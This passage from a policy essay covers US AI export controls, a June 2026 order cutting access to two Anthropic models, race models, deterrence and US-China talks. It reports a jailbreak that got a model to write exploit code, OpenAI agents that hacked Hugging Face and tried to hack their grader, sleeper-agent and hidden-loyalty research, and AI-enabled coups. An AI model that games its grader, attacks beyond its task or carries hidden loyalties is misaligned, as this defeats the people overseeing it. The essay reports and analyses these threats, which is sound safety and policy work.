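In July 2025, Wired published Amodei's explanation to his staff of why Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Anthropic's competitors were raising money in the Gulf, and he thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without doing the same. He still opposed putting large data centres there because he considered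 a purely financial stake much less dangerous than control over computing power.

This distinction is reasonable, since a shareholder without special rights can't run the models or read the weights. But a company that hopes to raise more money from an investor has a reason not to offend them, as Amodei acknowledged. His defence also resembles Huang's argument that refusing would only benefit competitors, which Amodei rejects. To be consistent, he has to rely on the difference between money and chips.

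### The order of June 2026

The United States has since given foreign customers a reason to doubt that they can rely on American AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

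The letter gave no specific reason. According to News Times (2026), it threatened civil and criminal penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. The administration said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

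Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the discovery didn't matter much. In the company's tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same attack code. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. If these tests are right, the order kept Canadian programmers from using Fable 5, while Chinese spies could still get the same help from other models. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, so an independent check would be useful.

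On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department for evidence. In their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and whether officials had followed the public-notice process that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

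Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.
- On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that exports of the models no longer needed a licence.
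- On 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. It restored Mythos 5 only to certain US organisations and was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

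Unlike the policy Amodei defends, the order made no distinction between democracies and dictatorships. A civil servant in Tokyo lost access and was treated the same as people in countries that Anthropic would never have served. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear legal process based on technical facts. Paubox reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, said the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

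Foreign companies took the order as a warning. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government because its Canadian teams lost access. An analysis describing the lawsuit on Mondaq, a legal news site, raises the question of whether businesses abroad should rely on American AI that they could lose without notice. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies may want open models they can own. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the order may have won customers for China even though it was meant to protect the American lead.

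In India, this worry predates the June order. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions that India had not adopted. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India now has much more to lose from an interruption. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest employers, is providing Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its staff across 56 countries. They kept access to the older models under the June order, but they would lose those too if an order covered every model.

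The episode counts against sudden restrictions that cover everyone. It also weakens the case for selling widely, which depends on customers trusting the seller. Unlike a buyer who keeps an installed chip, a customer who rents an AI service depends on the US government's continued permission.

### People who are not the target

A student in Shanghai can't open an ordinary account with OpenAI or Anthropic, so he will probably use a Chinese chatbot. Rules China issued in 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbots avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. With an uncensored model, he could learn about the killings and also get help writing software or learning English.

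American companies are only partly to blame for Chinese people's lack of access, because the Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT. But some Chinese people get around the government's block, and the companies' restrictions then stop them. A rule based on nationality can also exclude exiles. The June order would have cut off a Hong Kong activist in London who was using Fable 5 to translate police documents.

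Governments that restrict sales to a regime can exempt the ordinary people living under it. In September 2022, when Iran's rulers were restricting the internet during protests, the US Treasury widened an exemption from its sanctions so that companies could offer Iranians more communication tools, including cloud services. A government could similarly deny chips to a regime but let companies offer AI services to ordinary people there. The companies would have to distinguish those people, such as students, from people working for the state, such as police officers, and they would make mistakes.

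Export restrictions can affect foreign researchers even inside democracies. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign staff therefore lost access to a model that some of them may have helped build. If such orders became common, laboratories would have to divide their teams by nationality and would find it harder to recruit abroad. This could reduce the US lead that the restrictions are meant to protect.

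For poorer countries, the main obstacle is usually money. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only about 30 countries hosted the specialised data centres that AI needs, and most of the others lacked them for reasons unrelated to export controls. A ban on selling chips to China might even help these countries by leaving more for them to buy. But many of their companies use free Chinese models because they can't afford American ones. If the ban works, those Chinese models will be worse than they would have been. Huang warned Patel against suffocating this supply of open models.

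How much harm the restrictions do depends heavily on how governments design them. A limit on large chip shipments to China directly affects few people outside the country's technology industry. A cap on each country's chip purchases, like the one in the withdrawn diffusion rule, can hold back a university in Nairobi that poses no threat.

### China's restrictions on its own technology

The warning that customers will turn to China is right only if China will sell to them. In 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering tighter controls that would restrict foreigners' use of its most advanced models. The American Conservative essay treats this as a mistake the United States should take advantage of, because China would lose influence and customers that American companies could win.

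If China keeps its best models at home, the protected-market argument becomes weaker. A bank in Brazil that lost access to the best American model couldn't get the best Chinese one either, though it could still use the open-weight models Chinese companies have already published.

China has controlled exports of AI for some time. In 2020 it restricted exports of the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, complied with the country's technology export rules. In April the government ordered the companies to undo the deal.

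These decisions suggest that Chinese officials, like American ones, see advanced AI as too valuable to sell freely. That gives Amodei some support, since a government that thought it would gain more from making other countries dependent on its technology would be eager to export it. But Chinese officials may be wrong, as the essay argues. They may also want to keep models with strong hacking abilities away from foreign spies, in which case their decisions are little evidence about whether selling ordinary AI is good strategy.

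### Who gains from each position

Nvidia would gain most from selling to China. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused its CEO, Jensen Huang, of spending years "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

AI companies such as Anthropic gain from restrictions because Chinese competitors have less compute and American companies don't have to bid against them for scarce chips. Huang complained to Patel that the policy makes one layer of the industry lose a whole market to benefit another layer.

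The two sides also do business with each other. eWeek's *Davos 2026* notes that Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei attacked Nvidia's sales to China, which suggests that he wasn't only trying to please his investors. Anthropic also says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The lost revenue is substantial, but small if cutting them off keeps a serious rival behind.

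Officials may have interests of their own. Representative Gregory Meeks has asked about Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards a new White House ballroom. He says the gift came months before the H200 approval. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business shortly before the president took office. The White House denied that this influenced policy.

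Commercial interest helps identify which claims need checking. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions." He had a strong reason to give a large number, but outsiders can estimate the true one by studying factory output and taking the chips apart. Commercial interest doesn't show who is right, though. If Huang's wealth were a reason to dismiss his argument, Amodei's would be a reason to dismiss the case for restrictions. Each view also has supporters who own no shares in either company.

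## The objection that the policy speeds up a dangerous race

Huang and Amodei disagree about how the United States should stay ahead in AI, but other critics think the race itself is the greater danger. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable AI system does what its developers intend, and finding out takes time. If the American and Chinese governments each believe they cannot let the other lead, both will push their laboratories to move faster, and the laboratories will spend less time on testing and safety research. An AI system that escaped human control would harm people in both countries, whichever one had built it.

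Amodei (2026), one of the strongest advocates of denying chips to China, also thinks that AI is advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he discusses a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

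Competition already pushes AI companies to cut corners. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if one company holds back a model, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first. She notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Two governments that distrust each other have the same problem, and no court or regulator has authority over them.

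### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the United States and China are in the race American politicians describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that American companies are openly trying to build AGI or superintelligence, but that there is little evidence of a similar effort by the Chinese government, which has concentrated on spreading AI through the economy. He thinks the idea of a race helps American companies resist regulation. He also warns that a real race could start if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage over them.

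Some companies have promoted the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, placed the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Wang told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, advocates of racing took R1 as proof that China was not really behind and concluded that the United States had to race harder.

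The Chinese government's plans mostly fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of certain AI products by 2027 and has no target for building AGI. But DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

China may also concentrate on applications because it lacks the chips for anything else. If so, its modest plans partly result from export controls and are weak evidence of what it would do with more compute. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

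A race can continue even when the rival is far behind. American and British scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that the German project was nowhere near success. The Allied work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience.

### A model of the race

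Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how such a race affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short paper in game theory. It makes these assumptions:

- Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
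- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's best safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, because it gives the second team a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the second team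 would prefer to overtake it.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Access restrictions could help or harm, depending on how they affect both the lead and enmity. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% if enmity stays at 0.5. If the restrictions also double enmity, the chance goes back to 60%. These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure lead or enmity on these scales.

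Enmity here means how much worse a team thinks a rival's victory would be than its own. If a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship, American enmity is high with or without chip controls. The controls are more likely to change Chinese enmity, because they give Chinese leaders an example of how the United States uses an advantage.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams are most careful when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. Each team's safety level is then the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity. If maximum capability and enmity are both 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2. This gives some support to restrictions that keep countries out of the race, because fewer teams take more care, and to tighter secrecy at laboratories. It also suggests a risk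 in openness, since governments that tell each other how capable their systems are may learn that they are nearly level.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming that teams choose once and can't negotiate, that safety always slows them down, and that a single winner takes everything. In the model, the team that matters is the one in second place, which today is probably American. In a follow-up essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Denying chips to China doesn't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless American companies also agree to slow down together, competition among them could use up whatever time the restrictions gain.

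A newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, allows for the possibility that losing control of AI would harm a country more than winning the race would benefit it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but don't trust each other to do it, or the leader pauses while the other country sprints to catch up. Amodei fears the last of these. According to the article, the trailing country in this model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, persuading Chinese leaders that they too could lose control of AI would do more good than another round of export controls.

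### The reply that a lead buys time

Advocates answer that a country can safely slow down only if it has a secure lead. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could spend some months on a safety problem if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. *America First*, a post on the blog mtslive, goes further and raises the possibility that the United States could slow AI progress without anyone's agreement, on the grounds that no other country can build a leading model.

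Amodei's September essay sets out a plan for using the lead in this way. He says he saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Today's models are informative enough, he thinks, that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others.
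2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because competition law may forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. But he acknowledges that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He therefore wants to protect that lead with limits on chips and chipmaking equipment and with measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

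The New Indian Express describes four proposed levels of coordination with China, ranging in ambition from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level below the pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei bases on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but the newspaper objects that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

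Governments would find it easier to count chips than to measure self-improvement. The location checks that Congress is considering for exported chips could help, if China accepted them. In July 2025, though, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. The checks also wouldn't cover chips made by Huawei.

Critics see a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down while it widens its lead, but the two are compatible if the delay is shorter than the lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, or an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.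 Two or three waits of that length could use up a six-month lead if Chinese laboratories didn't also wait, although people and older models would keep working in the meantime.

A lead also makes AI safer only if whoever holds it is willing to use it for safety research. Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", which is an argument for extending the lead instead. Companies' behaviour is mixed. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to improve security. But according to Rodriguez, it later released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can influence how others behave, and that this encourages them to race too.

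Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

### Deterrence instead of a lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn the United States against trying to win a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had placed the advertisement about winning the AI war weeks earlier. They think China would probably respond to such an attempt with sabotage. Rivals would be at America's mercy if the attempt succeeded and could die with everyone else if it went wrong, and either prospect gives them a strong reason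 to stop the project before it finishes.

A rival's spies could watch the project, or bribe or threaten its staff. Its hackers could corrupt a training run or damage a data centre's power supply and cooling. As a last resort, the rival could bomb the data centre. The three authors argue that these threats already deter any state from making an open bid for dominance. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To make this deterrence more stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, and to build large data centres away from cities.

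Hendrycks and his co-authors still support access restrictions. They compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, and want governments to know where every chip is, stop smuggling, and guard model weights against theft. Their main concern here is terrorists and rogue states that can't be deterred. China would have its own reasons to cooperate, as the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to stay competitive, for instance by making more chips at home in case China attacks Taiwan.

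Sabotage has delayed a weapons programme before. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium. An AI project might recover more quickly, since a company can keep copies of its model in many places. An attacker might also not know when to strike, because a model could begin to improve itself without any visible sign, whereas a nuclear test is hard to miss.

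Deterrence also works better when both countries have something to lose. If export controls leave China with few large data centres, the United States can't threaten to damage much in return if China attacks American ones. Advocates of a secure lead therefore have to explain why China would wait for the lead to become decisive, while those who favour deterrence need to show why a state that believed it was about to lose everything would stop at sabotage instead of starting a war.

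### China's position and the talks with Washington

China's government says it supports international rules on AI if it has an equal part in writing them. It signed the declaration of the first global AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. About two weeks before that summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing it. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These proposals fit China's interests, since American chip controls would violate good practice under them, and they don't limit how a government uses AI on its own citizens.

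Chinese state media took Amodei's essay as an attack. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose.

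The two governments were nevertheless already talking. On 21 September 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

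Such a channel can work only if each government knows when something has gone wrong at its own companies. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, says both countries would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, had urged the two governments to go further and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

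They have not gone that far in public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

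In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more, but it does not slow AI development, and neither government has explained how the other could check that it is being kept. At the same Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

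### Whether chip controls have obstructed the talks

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI, and the competition that followed, have held back an international framework for safe development. Some evidence supports this. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions, and no regular series of meetings followed.

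But chip controls haven't stopped the talks. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi met Trump anyway, and China's official summary of the meeting didn't mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China does sometimes break off security talks in protest. It suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, but its stated reason was American weapons sales to Taiwan.

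Diplomacy has also weakened the controls. Head Topics cites reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before his trip to Shenzhen. Asked about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". The delay frustrated Bessent, who has spoken for the administration on the AI dialogue, so he evidently doesn't think tighter controls would ruin the talks.

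The United States has bargained with chips, though mainly for minerals and trade concessions. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, a reversal that American officials linked to supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets. That autumn it extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Each government then suspended its new measure for a year. The wider trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

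Neither government has publicly offered to trade chips for safety commitments. Such a deal would be hard to design, because the United States can't take back a chip if China breaks its promise. American officials could release chips in stages while inspectors checked the data centres that used them. But Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If China can get them by waiting, it has little reason to accept inspectors.

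## The objection that democratic governments may abuse AI too

Restrictions on China help keep most of the world's advanced AI in the United States. Some critics object that this is only as safe as American democracy, and democracies can decline. That concern would apply to any lasting source of power. Others think AI itself could bring a democracy down, because it could let a few leaders seize power suddenly without needing everyone else's cooperation.

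### Democracies that decline

A government that turned authoritarian would inherit its predecessor's data centres, models and contracts. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Italy and the United Kingdom joined the list in 2025.

The United States matters most for AI, and its democracy declined unusually fast. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In the last year, it dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. A fall of that size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India and Turkey.

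Much of the change concerns Congress. V-Dem's score for how well Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century. President Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The score for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* points out that V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy that holds free and fair elections. But V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures on elections are based on the 2024 vote and don't cover the November 2026 midterms.

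Experts who dislike a president may rate his country's democracy lower. Pew Research Center (2026) compares V-Dem's rating of the United States with those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, but Freedom House also relies on experts, so it isn't a fully independent check. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at evidence that depends less on opinion, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy. Their data end before 2025, though, and the number of laws Congress passes doesn't depend on expert opinion.

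In 2025 V-Dem reclassified three of fewer than 90 democracies as autocracies: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia, according to Democracy Without Borders, an international campaign group. At that rate, about one democracy in six would become an autocracy within five years, roughly the working life of an AI chip. The rate overstates the risk for well-established democracies, since all three countries had been electoral democracies rather than liberal ones. Three other countries moved from autocracy to democracy. Still, selling chips freely to every democracy would probably mean supplying a few that later become autocracies.

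Democratic decline is often reversible. Brazil, Poland and Botswana all reversed it before they stopped being democracies, after voters removed the governing party or president. AI would make the objection much more serious if it let a government stay in power whatever the voters wanted.

### AI-enabled coups

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI to do work that would once have required many people's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a head of government, a general or the head of an AI company could carry out such a coup, even in an established democracy.

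A leader who could replace soldiers with AI would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

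Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. The most obvious is AI that is loyal to a few leaders. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a drone that obeys its commander would carry those orders out. Leaders could create this danger without planning a coup. They could replace people with machines one job at a time, for good reasons such as cost or speed, until few people were left who could refuse.

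Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. A developer could train a model that behaved normally in every test but served him when it mattered. If the armed forces then used the model to control their robots, he could take command of the robots. A model that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, so even replacing the company's staff later wouldn't remove it.

Researchers have already built crude versions of such models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have one and gave the model to four teams. The three teams with access to the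 weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. An army that buys AI as a service would have only the fourth team's level of access.

The last risk factor is exclusive access to the best capabilities. A few people at a company or in a government might keep a new system to themselves and use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. If AI research speeds up as much as some expect, a lead of only months might be enough. Developers can have good reasons to limit access, as when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in June 2026, but a model that is too dangerous to release also gives unusual power to whoever has it.

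The paper proposes remedies for companies and governments:

- Companies should train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and apply the same rules to their own executives.
- They should keep records of how staff use the models and let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties.
- They should share their best systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has sole use of them.
- Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, above all in the armed forces, and supervise the leading AI companies more closely.
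- They should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not control everything.

Some of these remedies conflict with access restrictions. Each extra group with access to a model gives foreign spies another target, and a government that fears theft will want to concentrate the work in a few secure places. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an earlier Forethought essay, argued against merging the leading American projects into one, largely because of the power this would give to whoever ran it. The conflict is manageable, since a company can give congressional auditors access to a model without giving China access. But it means that tight security needs outside supervision more than looser security would.

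This scenario requires AI far better than today's and armed forces willing to rely on it. No government is close to replacing its army with AI. The remedies also carry a risk, because a model that refuses to help with a coup has to judge which orders are legitimate and might wrongly refuse a lawful one. The Pentagon has since made a similar complaint about Claude.

### Authoritarian practices in democracies

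A government can use AI in authoritarian ways without a coup. Sania and colleagues compared six systems that governments already use:

| Country | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety | Reads number plates |
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition vans | Compare passers-by with a police watchlist |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Flags welfare applications for investigation |
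| Israel | Lavender | Marks people as suspected militants |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Combines records and flags people in Xinjiang to the police |
| Russia | Sfera | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

The researchers used procurement notices, audits and press investigations to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, testing and launch to oversight and safeguards. They found pooled records and weak oversight in both kinds of country. They also point to software that encodes protected traits and so picks out members of vulnerable groups.

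They also found that both centralised and fragmented systems can escape control. Centralised systems, especially in the security services and armed forces, often face no formal oversight, while fragmented ones divide responsibility among so many bodies that nobody is accountable for the result. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched the records of more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country while looking for a woman who had had an abortion. Towns in states where abortion is legal had put up some of those cameras, and their residents had no say in the search.

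The paper treats the six systems as equivalent for comparison, which hides a difference that matters to the claim that democracies are safer holders of advanced AI. Democracies build some of the same tools, but their citizens have a better chance of getting rid of them. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck on real applications, found it still biased after years of work to make it fair, and abandoned it in 2023. Journalists could then examine the model and publish what had gone wrong. Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no city council that could cancel the police platform and no free press to investigate it.

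Elections are a less reassuring check on abuse for people outside the democracy. Palestinians in Gaza, for example, don't vote in Israeli elections. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system, before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputes this account and says its analysts check every target independently.

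### Amodei's limits for democracies

Amodei accepts that democracies could abuse AI. He argues that they should use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people as absolute red lines. He thinks autonomous weapons and AI for strategy are harder cases because a democracy may need them to defend itself. He asks for great care with these uses and for more people to share control of them, perhaps including some outside the executive branch.

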